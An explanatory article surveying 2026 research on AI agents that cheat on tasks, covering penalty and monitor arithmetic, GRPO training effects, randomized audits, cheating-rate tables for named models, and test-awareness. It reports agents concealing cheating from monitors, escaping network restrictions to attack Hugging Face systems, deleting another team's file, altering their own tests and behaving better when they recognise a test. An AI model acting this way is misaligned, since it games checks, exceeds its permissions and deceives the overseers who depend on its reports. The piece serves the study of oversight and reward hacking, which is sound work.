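Some tasks are impossible, and *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) examines how a penalty affects an agent that may face one. Suppose finishing a task earns 1 point. Honest work costs 0.3 points of effort, cheating costs 0.05, and concealing it costs another 0.1. The penalty is 2 points, and the monitor catches 80 per cent of open cheating but only 10 per cent of concealed cheating. The expected rewards are then:

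| Behaviour | Solvable task | Impossible task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.70 | 0 |
| Open cheating | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The penalty removes cheating on tasks the agent knows it can solve, but on impossible tasks it replaces open cheating with concealed cheating. By these figures, an agent that isn't sure which kind of task it faces should also cheat if it thinks the task has more than about a 7 per cent chance of being impossible.

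Rewarding the agent for reporting that a task is impossible can help. A reward above 0.65 makes an honest report better for the agent than concealed cheating, but a reward above 0.70 also makes it worthwhile to call a solvable task impossible, so someone may still have to check the reports.

Adding monitors helps less if they all miss the same things. Suppose each monitor catches 40 per cent of concealed cheating, and 20 per cent of the cheating falls in a shared blind spot. Outside the blind spot, each monitor independently catches half, so three together catch 0.8 × (1 − 0.5³), or 70 per cent of the total, and adding more cannot raise this above 80 per cent.

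*TAP* (2026) points out that GRPO, a common training method, can also cancel the effect of increasing the penalty. GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same task and rescales their rewards to a standard spread. Suppose seven of eight attempts earn 1 point, and the monitor catches the eighth, which receives −F. After rescaling, the eighth attempt's reward is about −2.6 whether F is 10 or 1,000, because a larger penalty also increases the spread. The penalty does not affect groups in which the monitor catches nothing.

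### Evidence that the agent cannot erase

Economists have studied the same condition in law enforcement, where heavier fines can make up for rarer inspections. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) applies it to AI agents. A person can't pay a fine larger than their wealth, but a developer can set an agent's penalty at any level. Rare audits can then deter every type of agent, provided the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent can't learn in advance which runs the developer will audit. If the agent can erase the evidence, the developer has to reduce the gain from violations or make concealment harder.

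Gans and Holden use these conditions to analyse an incident from July 2026, in which agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and broke into some systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Many of the agents already had the answers they needed, but kept attacking because they expected a check on how they had obtained those answers and wanted to defeat it. OpenAI's grader made no such check. The prospect of detection changed the agents' behaviour, but much of the change consisted of trying to hide what they had done.

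One alternative to penalizing detected cheating is to let the model learn from it, but confine what it learns to a separate set of parameters and delete them afterwards. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, using only small models and simple monitors. In their experiments, the method could also remove kinds of cheating that the monitor had missed.

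### How often current models cheat

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. Its test of reward hacking covers 20 models. As Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains, each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. These are some of the results, including figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

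| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes more than tampering with a score. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. The share of runs in which an agent altered its own tests therefore cannot exceed these figures and may be much lower.

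In June 2025, the evaluation group METR had reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that models were exploiting faults in its scoring code to get high scores. METR used different tasks, so the two sets of results don't show a trend. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers better evidence of a trend because it compares 44 model versions. Cheating was more common in later versions until July 2026, when the newest GPT, Gemini and Kimi models cheated in 95 to 100 per cent of episodes. Several families have had lower rates since then, and five of the 16 versions from this later period account for nearly two thirds of the cheating in it. The researchers identified July as the turning point only after seeing the data, so it still needs to be checked against later releases.

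The wording of the task can matter as much as the model. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents tests that contradicted the written specification. Five of seven models cheated, in 88 per cent of episodes overall. With one added sentence stating which instruction took priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes. Some of the measured cheating therefore comes from unclear instructions, which a developer can easily correct.

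Low rates may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs in an environment designed to elicit cheating. When the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same statement lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took only a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

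### Models that act on what they think the grader wants

A model that changes its behaviour when told about a test resembles the later versions of o3, which kept or broke a promise largely according to what they believed their grader rewarded. For such a model, the p in the incentive condition is the detection rate it expects, not the actual one. A developer could deter it with a check that doesn't exist, as long as the model believes the check is real and sees no way around it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also believed there was a check, but they looked for a way to defeat it.

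An online discussion of the o3 experiment by Højmark and colleagues raises the concern that more capable models may recognise the invented documents as false, which would make the method understate how much they seek reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. Reward-seeking may spread because training covers many tasks. A trick that exploits one faulty test is useless on most other tasks, but working out what the grader rewards can raise the score on all of them.
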